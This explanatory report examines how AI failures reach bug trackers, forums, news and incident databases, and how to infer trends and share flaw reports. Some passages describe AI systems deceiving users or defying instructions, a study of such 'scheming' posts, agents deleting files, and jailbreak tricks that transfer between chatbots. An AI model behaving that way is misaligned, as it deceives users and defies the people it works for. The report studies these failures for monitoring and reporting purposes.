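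Fraud and impersonation are prominent partly because they make clear stories, with a date, a victim and often a sum of money or a picture. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photos of female classmates into fake nude images, which then circulated in messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, and a pupil who had kept the images private might never have been caught. Where Li, Bickersteth and colleagues could identify the tool behind such images, it was built on an openly available model, which people can run without a provider monitoring their use.

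Less visible abuse may have no such moment of discovery. When a controlling partner uses a chatbot to word threats, the messages appear to be the partner's own. Children may be too ashamed to tell an adult about sexual images, or may not know that the images exist. Harm that builds up over months of conversation rarely involves a single event that a journalist could report. Jiao and colleagues note that every incident in their collection came through a third party, such as a reporter, regulator or litigant, and none contains a child's own account.

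### Was it a deepfake?

Several companies in the incidents that Li, Bickersteth and colleagues studied had lost money to *deepfakes*, AI-generated imitations of real people, in these cases the companies' own executives. An invented example shows how hard it can be to establish that a deepfake was used. Omar keeps the books at a furniture shop. He joins a video call with someone who looks and sounds like the shop's owner and follows an instruction to send $40,000 to a new supplier. The owner, who was on a flight at the time, knows nothing about the call. The local newspaper calls the incident a deepfake.

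The bank can show where the money went, and the airline can confirm that the owner was on the plane. If the call took place as Omar describes it, this is good evidence that someone impersonated the owner. But the caller could have played old footage of the owner over a bad connection while a human mimic spoke. Omar could also have stolen the money and invented the conversation. The police need to rule out both possibilities before they attribute the fraud to AI.

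A recording would help, but detection software makes mistakes. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. If investigators had put the chance of a deepfake at 50%, a positive result raises it to 90%. If they had put it at 20%, it rises only to 69% (0.18 ÷ 0.26). Video calls also compress the picture, which can leave marks that resemble signs of manipulation.

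The video-call company may have better evidence, such as the caller's account and network address. The strongest evidence would be a voice-cloning provider's record that a customer had uploaded the owner's voice and generated the words Omar heard. But investigators would have to know which provider to ask, and there would be no such record if the fraudster had used a model on a private computer. The proof might then exist only on that computer, which the police would have to find and seize. An editor at an incident database would probably have only the newspaper story, and so should write "alleged deepfake".

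Even proof of a deepfake wouldn't show that the fraud depended on AI. Fraudsters impersonated company bosses by email long before they could imitate a face, and Omar might have paid after an email too. This hardly matters to the shop, because calling the owner back on a known number before making a transfer protects against both. It matters much more to a legislator deciding whether to require voice-cloning companies to check that a speaker has consented.

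## Do different channels find the same failures?

Omar's bank, the video-call company and the local newspaper would each have information about a different part of the same fraud. Comparing whole channels is harder, because researchers seldom know whether a bug report and a news story concern the same failure. They usually compare the kinds of failure reported in each channel, or how many of the reported failures they can reproduce. The results depend heavily on which reports the researchers choose.

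### Reproducing old bug reports

*Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) introduced defect4ML, a set of 100 bugs that other researchers could rerun to test debugging tools. The bugs came from programs that used TensorFlow or Keras, and all predate ChatGPT. Morovati and colleagues reproduced 62 of the 1,777 GitHub records they reviewed (3.5%) and 38 of the 1,296 Stack Overflow posts (2.9%). The paper's introduction gives 5.3% and 3.34%, which don't match these counts. The difference between the rates calculated from the counts is small enough to be due to chance.

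Morovati and colleagues rejected records for many reasons unrelated to whether the bug was real. They excluded bugs in programs that used old versions of Python or machine-learning libraries, as well as commit messages that weren't in English. They searched GitHub for code changes described with words such as "fix" or "error", which also turned up a correction to a README file. Some of the Stack Overflow posts they reviewed were conceptual questions that didn't involve a bug. None of the 169 bugs from one earlier collection passed these filters.

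Other records failed because they lacked information. Most Stack Overflow posts left out the data and exact library versions that Morovati and colleagues needed to rerun a bug. The posts also tended to contain only a fragment of code, which the researchers had to complete with default settings. Repairs were even harder to check, because only 10 of the 75 faulty applications from GitHub came with tests that could confirm the fix. None of the reproducible Stack Overflow posts had tests, so for those the researchers relied on which answer was marked as accepted.

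In a later study, *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) tried to fill such gaps before giving up on a bug. They generated missing data, rebuilt models from written descriptions, guessed settings and added missing libraries. They reproduced 148 of the 165 bugs they attempted (90%). The work took about 280 hours, or 1.7 hours per bug.

The way they chose bugs made success more likely. They took only Stack Overflow posts that had some code, an accepted answer and no negative score, and they dropped posts without a measurement of how badly the model performed. Some of their bugs came from defect4ML, which Morovati and colleagues had already reproduced. Like the earlier study, theirs covers models that developers built or trained themselves, rather than hosted chatbots.

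Some of the 148 reproductions are also more convincing than others. If a bug produced an error message, Shah and colleagues checked that the same message appeared. If it only made a model perform badly, they ran the code five times and accepted an average within 5% of the reported figure. One user complained that a model wasn't learning, and described the data only as sequences of 80 numbers with a target between 1 and 3. They generated both the sequences and the targets at random, and saw the same symptom. But random targets contain no pattern to learn, so a correct model might have done badly too.

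The two rates differ so much mainly because Morovati and colleagues wanted complete bugs for a benchmark, while Shah and colleagues wanted to know what a patient engineer could recover from an incomplete report. Neither rate measures how many reports were true. In an experiment with 22 developers, those who received hints about what to supply reproduced 23% more bugs and took 24% less time. Language models can now do some of this work, though maintainers reject AI-written reproducers more often than other ones. If the provider of a hosted chatbot has replaced the model since the report, an outsider can't rebuild the missing part.

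### Bugs in AI agents

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison of the same two sites. It studies bugs in agents, programs that let a language model use tools such as a search engine or a database. Of its 1,268 posts and pieces of code, 951 came from Stack Overflow and the rest from GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Two doctoral students labelled the Stack Overflow and GitHub bugs. The researchers used the Hugging Face material only to test a program that labels bugs automatically. The table shows some of the results.

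| | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of bug** | | |
| Faulty logic | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| Wrong settings | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Variable or function not set up properly | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Model can't do the requested task | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Program can't read the model's output | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| **Effect** | | |
| Crash | 60.6% | 47.0% |
| Incorrect output | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| Unknown | 6.6% | 27.0% |

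Faulty logic is the most common type on both sites. Problems with the model or its output are rarer on GitHub, probably because developers usually run into them early and solve them before the project has a public history of fixes. For example, someone building a first agent may find that the model returns a paragraph where the program expects a list, and ask about it on Stack Overflow.

The difference in crashes comes mostly from missing information on GitHub. Descriptions of code changes there often say what the developer changed but not what had gone wrong, so the students had to mark many effects as unknown. Without the unknowns, crashes make up 65% of the effects on Stack Overflow and 64% on GitHub. This explanation assumes that the unknown effects resemble the known ones, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that agents on GitHub crash less.

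The comparison has other weaknesses. Islam and colleagues developed their categories on Stack Overflow posts, then used GitHub to check that the same bugs existed there, so they could easily have put a kind of failure found only on GitHub into an existing category. Their GitHub sample consisted of closed issues and changes whose descriptions contained the word "fix", which leaves out everything nobody had repaired. They used only Stack Overflow posts with enough code and detail to diagnose. Both samples therefore favour bugs that an engineer can explain, so it isn't surprising that they look alike.

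In the test on Hugging Face, the labelling program matched 39.4% of the human labels when given only a post's title and text, and 59.3% when also given the replies that contained the solution. A researcher who collects only a forum's opening posts will therefore have a good record of the symptoms but miss many of the causes.

### Failures of downloaded models

People who run a language model on their own computers can see much more of the system than Dana could, and they report different things. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the official GitHub issue trackers of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, three families of models that anyone can download. Of 5,302 issues, 2,176 contained words such as "crash" or "incorrect", and two rounds of reading confirmed 705 of those as failures.

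The program crashed in 61% of the cases, produced wrong or unusable output in 34%, and was slow or froze in the rest. Yu and colleagues traced 320 failures (45%) to the environment, such as incompatible libraries or too little memory, and about another 25% to the user's settings or code. One user found that a model ran six to seven times slower inside a container, a packaged set of software, than outside it. The cause was a faulty library in the package.

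Even bad output often came from the software running the model or its settings. Of 239 cases of bad output, 67 came from incompatible software, 63 from wrong settings, and 41 from defects in how the software splits text into the units a model processes or handles the special markers that structure a conversation. A user who sees gibberish might reasonably conclude that the model is bad, even though the software is feeding it scrambled text.

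Yu and colleagues conclude that the main reliability problem is the complexity of deployment rather than flaws in the models. This is well supported for people who install models themselves. Two people labelled every failure, with agreement above 0.92. But the study's categories of cause cover the environment, settings, data files and program code, and none fits a model that runs as intended but states something false. Its search terms and its requirement that failures be confirmed probably also excluded many complaints about ordinary wrong answers. The study therefore can't show that such answers are rare.

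The mix of reported failures also changes as the software matures, since users have more time to notice bad output once a model is easy to install. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the share of failures involving bad output rose from 14% to 29%, while the total number of reported failures fell by 68%.

### Conversations behind the incidents

Public incident records show nearly the opposite pattern. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites to find failures of text-based AI systems that could hurt the organisation running them. It attributed 76% of the incidents it analysed to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and only 9% to technical flaws.

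Most of this contrast comes from which failures reach the public. A model that crashes on somebody's computer gives no answer, so it can't mislead a customer, and no newspaper will write about it. A chatbot can run normally while presenting a made-up discount as fact. The two studies also looked at different users, since people who talk to a company's chatbot never deal with the software libraries or memory it runs on.

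The 76% figure is also less certain than the causes Yu and colleagues found, because Le Jeune and colleagues worked from published accounts. They cite the Air Canada chatbot case, for example, in which the tribunal never learned why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. An outdated page or a badly configured search can produce a false answer that looks the same as one the model invented. Technical flaws may therefore have caused some of the incidents attributed to the model.

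Le Jeune and colleagues have better evidence of what the systems said. They kept only the 68 cases for which the exact conversation, or a large part of it, was public and credible. In one, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist and then correctly described her political career. A researcher can run such a conversation through other software, but can't do that with a news story that only reports that a chatbot defamed someone. However, requiring a transcript removed most of the incidents and probably favoured the short, shocking exchanges that people like to screenshot.

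They then tested whether existing safeguards would have caught the failures. To measure false alarms, they also wrote a corrected version of each of the 68 bad conversations, in which the chatbot behaved properly. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of the bad conversations and none of the corrected ones. Microsoft's Azure service flagged 33 bad conversations and one corrected one. LLM Guard, which combines several detectors, flagged 52 bad conversations but also 35 corrected ones, which would make it unusable for most businesses.

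General-purpose language models did much better when asked to act as moderators. GPT-4o caught 61 with five false alarms, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 60 with three. They had an advantage because their instructions included the hazard categories that Le Jeune and colleagues had drawn from the incidents. GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected versions, which people then edited, so it may have been more likely to approve them.

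The test was also lenient toward safeguards that read one message at a time. A flag on any message in a bad conversation counted as a success, even if the safeguard had flagged only the user's messages. In the corrected conversations, only flags on the chatbot's messages counted as false alarms. The test may therefore overstate how many incidents these safeguards would have prevented.

More than a third of the incidents involved false or fabricated information, which a filter for offensive language cannot detect. For example, "You have 60 days to return the sofa" is polite, and a safeguard could detect the error only by checking the shop's returns policy. The public record was useful here because it showed that many safeguards were designed to catch the wrong kind of failure.

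### What developers worry about

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 developers who build software on top of existing models, then surveyed 86 more. They also sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database by the concerns raised in the interviews, and an incident could fall under several concerns.

| Concern | Raised in interviews (of 16) | Average importance in survey (of 5) | Share of incidents |
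|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Problems in the data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in the model's original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |

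The developers rated data problems highest, but these are rare in the incidents. They rated irresponsible use lowest, though it appears in almost a third of the incidents. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that developers pay too little attention to misuse.

The ratings are weak support for that conclusion. They range only from 4.21 to 4.56, so the developers thought every problem was important. The survey also asked how important each problem was, not how often it happened, and a bank's developer can reasonably worry most about a data leak that has never occurred.

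The incident records, for their part, can miss problems in training data. If a hiring tool rejects women because of its training data, a journalist can document the rejections but may never see the data. The incident will then count as biased output, and the tally will omit the data problem that caused it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a database built from the user's side contains few reports about data.

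The survey and the database also covered different kinds of systems. About 71% of the survey respondents described software that processes language and 15% described software that processes images, while in the database the shares were 38% and 43%. Safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, made up 20% of the incidents but 9% of the respondents' projects. A car running a red light is a typical reliability failure in the database, but someone who builds a customer-service chatbot has little reason to worry about it.

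Developers' reports of their own practices are better evidence for the concern about misuse. They said they test less regularly for misuse than for problems with the model's behaviour (an average of 2.94 against 3.22 on a four-point scale), and the difference was statistically significant. Collecting users' feedback about failures was the least common practice in the survey, and about 13% of respondents never did it. Several open-source developers told the interviewers that they released their software "as is" and rarely looked at feedback afterwards. Developers like these probably won't learn about misuse from the people who see it.

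### Error or a different view?

The table summarises what each source tends to contain. The Reddit entry draws on the study of seven chatbots, in which reliability was the largest category of complaint.

| Source | Faulty component | Bad answer | Harm to people or society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues and fixes | Common, often with versions and a tested repair | Mostly unusable output, such as gibberish or repetition | Rare |
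| Stack Overflow | Common, especially while someone is building the software | Mainly when it breaks a program | Rare |
| Reddit | Users usually have to guess | Common, in the users' own words | Some personal accounts |
| Public incident databases | Seldom known | Common if it caused harm and somebody published it | Common, including misuse |
| Developers' interviews and surveys | Feared causes, such as bad data | Expected problems, such as bias or invented facts | Seldom in detail |

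When two sources give different figures for how common a type of failure is, usually both are correct. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot gave the 60-day answer because someone had connected it to the wrong document. A researcher reading the supplier's tickets would count one configuration fault, while another reading the newspaper would count one case of false information that cost a customer $900. Their totals for each type of failure would differ even though they had counted the same event.

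But when two channels disagree about the cause of the same event, at least one account must be incomplete or wrong. If the incident database records that the model invented the 60-day rule, but the supplier's engineer can make the error disappear by reconnecting the right document, the engineer is right. Similarly, in the complaints about Claude Code, a user had labelled the problem as one with the model, but the faults Anthropic could identify were in the software around it. The engineer is better placed to identify the cause but not to assess the harm, since a ticket closed as "fixed" doesn't show that Dana got her money back.

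None of these six studies followed a set of failures through more than one channel, so they can't show how many failures in a bug tracker also reached a forum or a newspaper. A chatbot supplier could find out for its own product by matching a month of tickets, forum posts and news stories to its conversation logs. It would then know which failures people had reported through only one channel and which appeared only in the logs.

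## What can be inferred from the number of reports?

A chatbot supplier with complete logs could count its errors directly. Journalists, regulators and customers usually have only the number of reports, which is the product of three other numbers:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that enter the record

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations or miles driven. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that a raw count of reports mixes exposure with other factors.

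Suppose the furniture shop's supplier runs chatbots for many shops. In the first year the chatbots handle 1 million conversations, 2,000 of which cost a customer money, and 20 of those cases (1%) reach an incident database. In the second year the number of conversations triples to 3 million and the number of recorded cases doubles to 40.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if 1% of harms enter the database | Year 2, if 0.5% do |
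|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Actual harms | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 conversations | 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The 40 records could mean that the chatbots have become safer or more dangerous. If the database still captures 1% of harms, harms per conversation have fallen by a third. But if it now captures only 0.5% because journalists have lost interest in chatbot mistakes, harms per conversation have risen by a third.

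Anyone who doubts a trend can run this calculation backwards to find what change in the recorded share would account for it, then judge whether that change is plausible. Here, harm per conversation would be unchanged if the recorded share had fallen from 1% to 0.67%.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database:

1. **Detection:** somebody can notice the harm.
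2. **Attribution:** somebody recognises that an AI system played a part.
3. **Recording:** a record of the harm exists and survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

If a harm has a 50% chance of passing each filter it reaches, its chance of passing all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If the chance at each filter is 90%, its chance of passing all six is 53%. One strict filter is enough to keep most harms out. If five filters each let 90% through and the other lets 5% through, about 3% pass all six.

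Sudden, dramatic harms to people who speak English and are willing to complain get reported most easily. In one case from the collection that Jiao and colleagues studied, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Everyone present could see what had happened and what had caused it.

Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with that of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. The rejected applicants may never learn why they were turned down. None of them can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. A private settlement can also keep a harm from passing the fourth filter, even if everyone involved understands it. If the shop had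 refunded Dana on condition that she kept quiet, there would have been no newspaper story.

Harms that develop slowly tend to be recorded only when they end in a crisis. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who formed an attachment to a Character.AI persona over several months and died by suicide in 2024.

The filters also distort comparisons between types of harm. If two harms are equally common, but one has a 90% chance of passing each filter and the other has a 50% chance, the database will hold 34 cases of the first for every case of the second. A pie chart of incidents by type is therefore poor evidence of which harms are common.

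Some research avoids the problem by not estimating frequencies. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that sampling bias heavily affects the AI Incident Database, and instead compare similar incidents that did and did not draw a public response from the company involved. They found, for example, that companies did not respond more readily when it was clear who had built and deployed the system. This is a sensible use of a biased collection, but since editors began tagging responses, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

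### A framework that can decline to answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to judge trends despite these gaps. An analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. In Dana's case, the question could be how many of the customers who ask a furniture shop's chatbot about returns lose money each year because of a wrong answer. A question this narrow keeps the analyst from counting different harms together, such as a lost refund and a stolen identity.

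The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Compulsory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | User numbers multiplied by a survey result |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | A panel's estimate of unreported cases |
| 4 | Abstain | The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

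The two trends together give one of four labels.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A fifth label, "unclassifiable", covers trends that are too uncertain or too flat (a change of less than about 5%). The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. Software draws thousands of random values from these ranges and counts how often each label results. It then shifts weight to "unclassifiable" if the direction of either trend is uncertain.

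The method works best where the law requires reports. The number of relevant automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the US road safety regulator nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4, and "mitigating" received 91% of the weight. The mileage is less reliable than the crash count because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it partly from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. Still, the crash rate fell as long as the vehicles drove more than about 108 million miles in 2025.

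### Chatbots and self-harm

The framework's main example has much weaker data. It concerns the number of conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, in which someone in the US sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It estimated that these records described a total of two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The number of records therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold.

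The difference comes from records that summarise many cases. Six of the twelve records in 2025 concerned individuals, three described safety tests that had provoked bad replies, and three were summaries. Two of the summaries account for almost all of the increase. One gave OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other gave a count of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. The OECD's monitor had 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed summaries and duplicates, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025, with an estimated harm of one and four respectively.

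Mengesha and colleagues use database totals as a lower bound, reasoning that the true amount of harm can't be smaller than the amount already recorded. This holds only if the records count actual harm. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts should be counted as exposed rather than harmed, because the chatbot may have replied well. A persona that nobody has talked to hasn't harmed anyone. So 10,014 isn't a safe minimum for 2025, although this hardly affects the result, because the main estimate is in the millions.

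No source counts these conversations directly, so that estimate combines several partial ones:

1. Figures on ChatGPT's users and market share suggest that chatbots had about 34 million weekly users in the US in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
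3. OpenAI also published test results for several models, which Mengesha and colleagues convert into a share of bad replies: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applied to the conversations, this gives about 2.4 million harmful ones in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the result was 58.6% "mitigating", 31.6% "unclassifiable" and 9.8% "escalating". Mengesha and colleagues chose the label "mitigating", with medium confidence. The label can sound too reassuring, since by the same estimates there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

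The 58.6% is also easy to misread because it is the figure after the software shifts weight to "unclassifiable". Before that shift, the same inputs give about an 82% chance that harm per conversation fell while exposure rose. Neither figure accounts for the main weakness, which is that the harm estimate is just the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's test results. Dividing harm by exposure therefore largely cancels errors in the number of users and leaves only OpenAI's assessment of its own models.

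OpenAI ran those tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The figures may also not apply well to other companies' products, especially companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users say. But if OpenAI tested every model the same way, the improvement in ChatGPT could be real even if the percentages are wrong for ordinary conversations.

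### When to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify several other harms, including wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. The AI Incident Database had six matching records in 2022 and six in 2024, but the estimated number of people harmed rose from six to between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in each of those years. Depending on the source, the problem was stable or growing fast. There was also no good measure of exposure, because nobody keeps a national count of how often state and local police use the technology.

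Cyberattacks that use AI were just as hard to judge. In Verizon's annual breach reports, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while the total for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year, which could explain the fall. The number of attempted attacks is unknown, because attackers don't announce them and a bank has little reason to publicise one that failed.

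Declining to infer a trend from the number of reports is useful because it shows regulators which figure to collect. For facial recognition, a yearly count of police searches would be a good start. Inferring a trend from the six records from each year would hide the need for that count.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

*Capture-recapture* is a method for estimating the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Suppose one incident database holds 200 cases of a certain harm, another holds 150, and 60 cases appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 150 cases, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all cases, its 200 cases imply a total of 500. In general:

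N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists, m is the overlap and N is the estimated total. Together the two databases hold 290 different cases, so about 210 would be missing from both. Chapman's correction, a standard adjustment for small numbers, changes the total only slightly, to 497.

The calculation assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear in the other. Incident databases break this assumption because they draw on the same news coverage. Suppose there are 2,000 harms in total, of which newspapers covered 500. One database includes 40% of the covered cases (200) and the other independently includes 30% (150), so they share 12% (60). These are the same figures as before, so the formula again gives 500. This is the correct number of harms covered by newspapers, but it leaves out the other 1,500, which had no chance of entering either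 list.

The estimate falls further if both databases favour famous cases. With an overlap of 100 instead of 60, the formula gives 300 cases, fewer than the newspapers covered. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources, so an estimate from these two would be much too low.

Aviation researchers have faced an extreme version of the problem. The project behind *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a merged collection of accident records, planned to compare its data with two worldwide lists and estimate how many events all three had missed. It dropped the plan because the collection already included both lists, so the overlap would have come from the merging and could not have supported an estimate.

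Using very different channels creates the opposite error, an overestimate. Bug trackers mostly record technical faults and newspapers mostly record harm to people, so few cases appear in both. If the overlap in the example were three, the formula would give 10,000. Poor matching has the same effect, since a case described differently in the two lists is counted as two.

These errors can't be detected from the result alone. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a three-list version of the method on the logs of AI agents, where the true number of actions was known. When the logs lost entries independently, the method's 95% range contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made losses a fifth more likely for actions that one of the logs couldn't record. The range contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, yet it was barely wider.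 For AI incidents, the method needs at least one list that doesn't depend on publicity, such as a random survey of users.

### Can a trend be right when the level is wrong?

As with disease surveillance, an incomplete record can still show a trend if it catches a constant share of cases. Mengesha and colleagues assume this share is constant when they say that trends are more robust than totals, and researchers have been able to check that assumption in one area.

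California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database recorded at most four incidents a month. The two series hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.123. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

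This is strong evidence against reading month-to-month changes in the database as changes in risk. It is weaker evidence about longer trends, because counts between zero and four vary a lot by chance, and yearly totals might agree better. The database's counts also seem to include some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which the state's reports wouldn't cover.

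Reporting delays also distort the counts. Reports of self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event, so the latest months in the database will usually look safer than they were.

Surges in attention are harder to correct for. After a fatal crash, journalists may cover minor collisions they would have ignored a month earlier. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents in the database rose sharply after deaths involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, then returned to normal within six to twelve months. They attribute the decline to pressure on the industry from regulators and the courts, but fading media interest could also explain it.

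Coverage of incidents can also lead to more reports. A post on the AI Incident Database's blog in early 2026 called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Such coverage probably helps more victims and reporters recognise deepfakes, which would raise the next count even if fraud had not increased.

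One possible check is to compare the growth in incidents with the growth in discussion. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared conversations that seemed to show AI systems deceiving users or defying instructions. They found 65 separate incidents in the first month, which began in mid-October 2025, and 319 in the last, which ended in mid-March 2026. Incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, while posts about such behaviour grew by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3.

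General interest in the subject therefore explains only part of the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have used AI agents more or become better at posting convincing evidence. They had no figure for agent use, so the study can't show that agents became more likely to misbehave. Dividing by the number of posts can also overcorrect. If agents delete more people's files, more people will complain, so some of the extra discussion results from the problem being measured.

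Over longer periods, coverage may shrink as AI failures stop being news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. The incident index combines the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and companies' own figures on banned accounts and harmful content. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period.

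Trout and colleagues recalculated the result 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of them. The decline therefore doesn't depend on any one source, but a bias that most of the sources share could still explain it. If harm per use had stayed level, the recorded share would have to have fallen by about 80% in two years. That would be a large drop, but Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing.

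The size of the decline also depends heavily on which figures are compared. Incidents in the AI Incident Database fell by 91% relative to companies' spending on access to AI models, which grew 25-fold in two years. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The second comparison has the advantage of covering a single company, but a company that gets better at finding violations will report more of them, which could hide a larger improvement.

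## How can reports be shared and combined across channels?

If the supplier built the furniture shop's chatbot on a model that other companies also use, their chatbots may invent returns periods too, so Dana's complaint could matter to those companies and their customers. One system could deliver her report to all of them, but working out whether 200 unconfirmed complaints point to a real fault is a statistical problem that needs a different kind of system.

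### One form, several recipients

A trick that gets round one chatbot's safety rules often works on others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to warn a dozen affected organisations. In practice, many flaws are reported to only one developer. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a central office, the Disclosure Coordination Center, to pass standardised reports to everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues designed the FLARE-AI form to do much of this work with software.

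The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual abuse images of children. If it involves such images, the report stops there and the form directs the person to authorities who handle them. Otherwise, the first two answers decide the type of report. Harm without an attacker, as in Dana's case, is reported as a real-world incident, and harm with one as a security incident. If there has been no harm yet, the flaw is reported as a vulnerability if an attacker could use it and as a hazard if not.

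Only six fields are compulsory, and they cover basics such as which system failed, what happened and what the impact was. Further questions, up to about 30 fields in total, appear only when relevant, so Dana wouldn't have to say what access an attacker would need. She could answer "unknown" if she couldn't tell which model the chatbot used.

Every item in the resulting file has a label that software can interpret, so a developer's system can read the model's name and send the report to the right team. The reporter can download the file or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI preselects some of these recipients based on the answers.

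The person who fills in the labels can get them wrong. In the sample report from Longpre and colleagues, the system field contains GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description names only two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Software that read only the system field would file the report under the wrong model.

FLARE-AI was still a demo when it opened on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it gave the reporter a list of suitable recipients and a file to send. One working link is to the CERT Coordination Center, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Experts there review each report and, if it seems justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that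 lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. Human review is valuable because a coordinator can look for the same weakness elsewhere, while routing software is limited to the models the reporter named.

Other organisations are building similar systems. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation presented SAFE, a platform for exchanging reports of AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE — глобальную платформу для обмена ИИ-инцидентами в формате RFC*). Unless these platforms share reports with each other, researchers will again have to decide which one to use.

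### What the consultations showed

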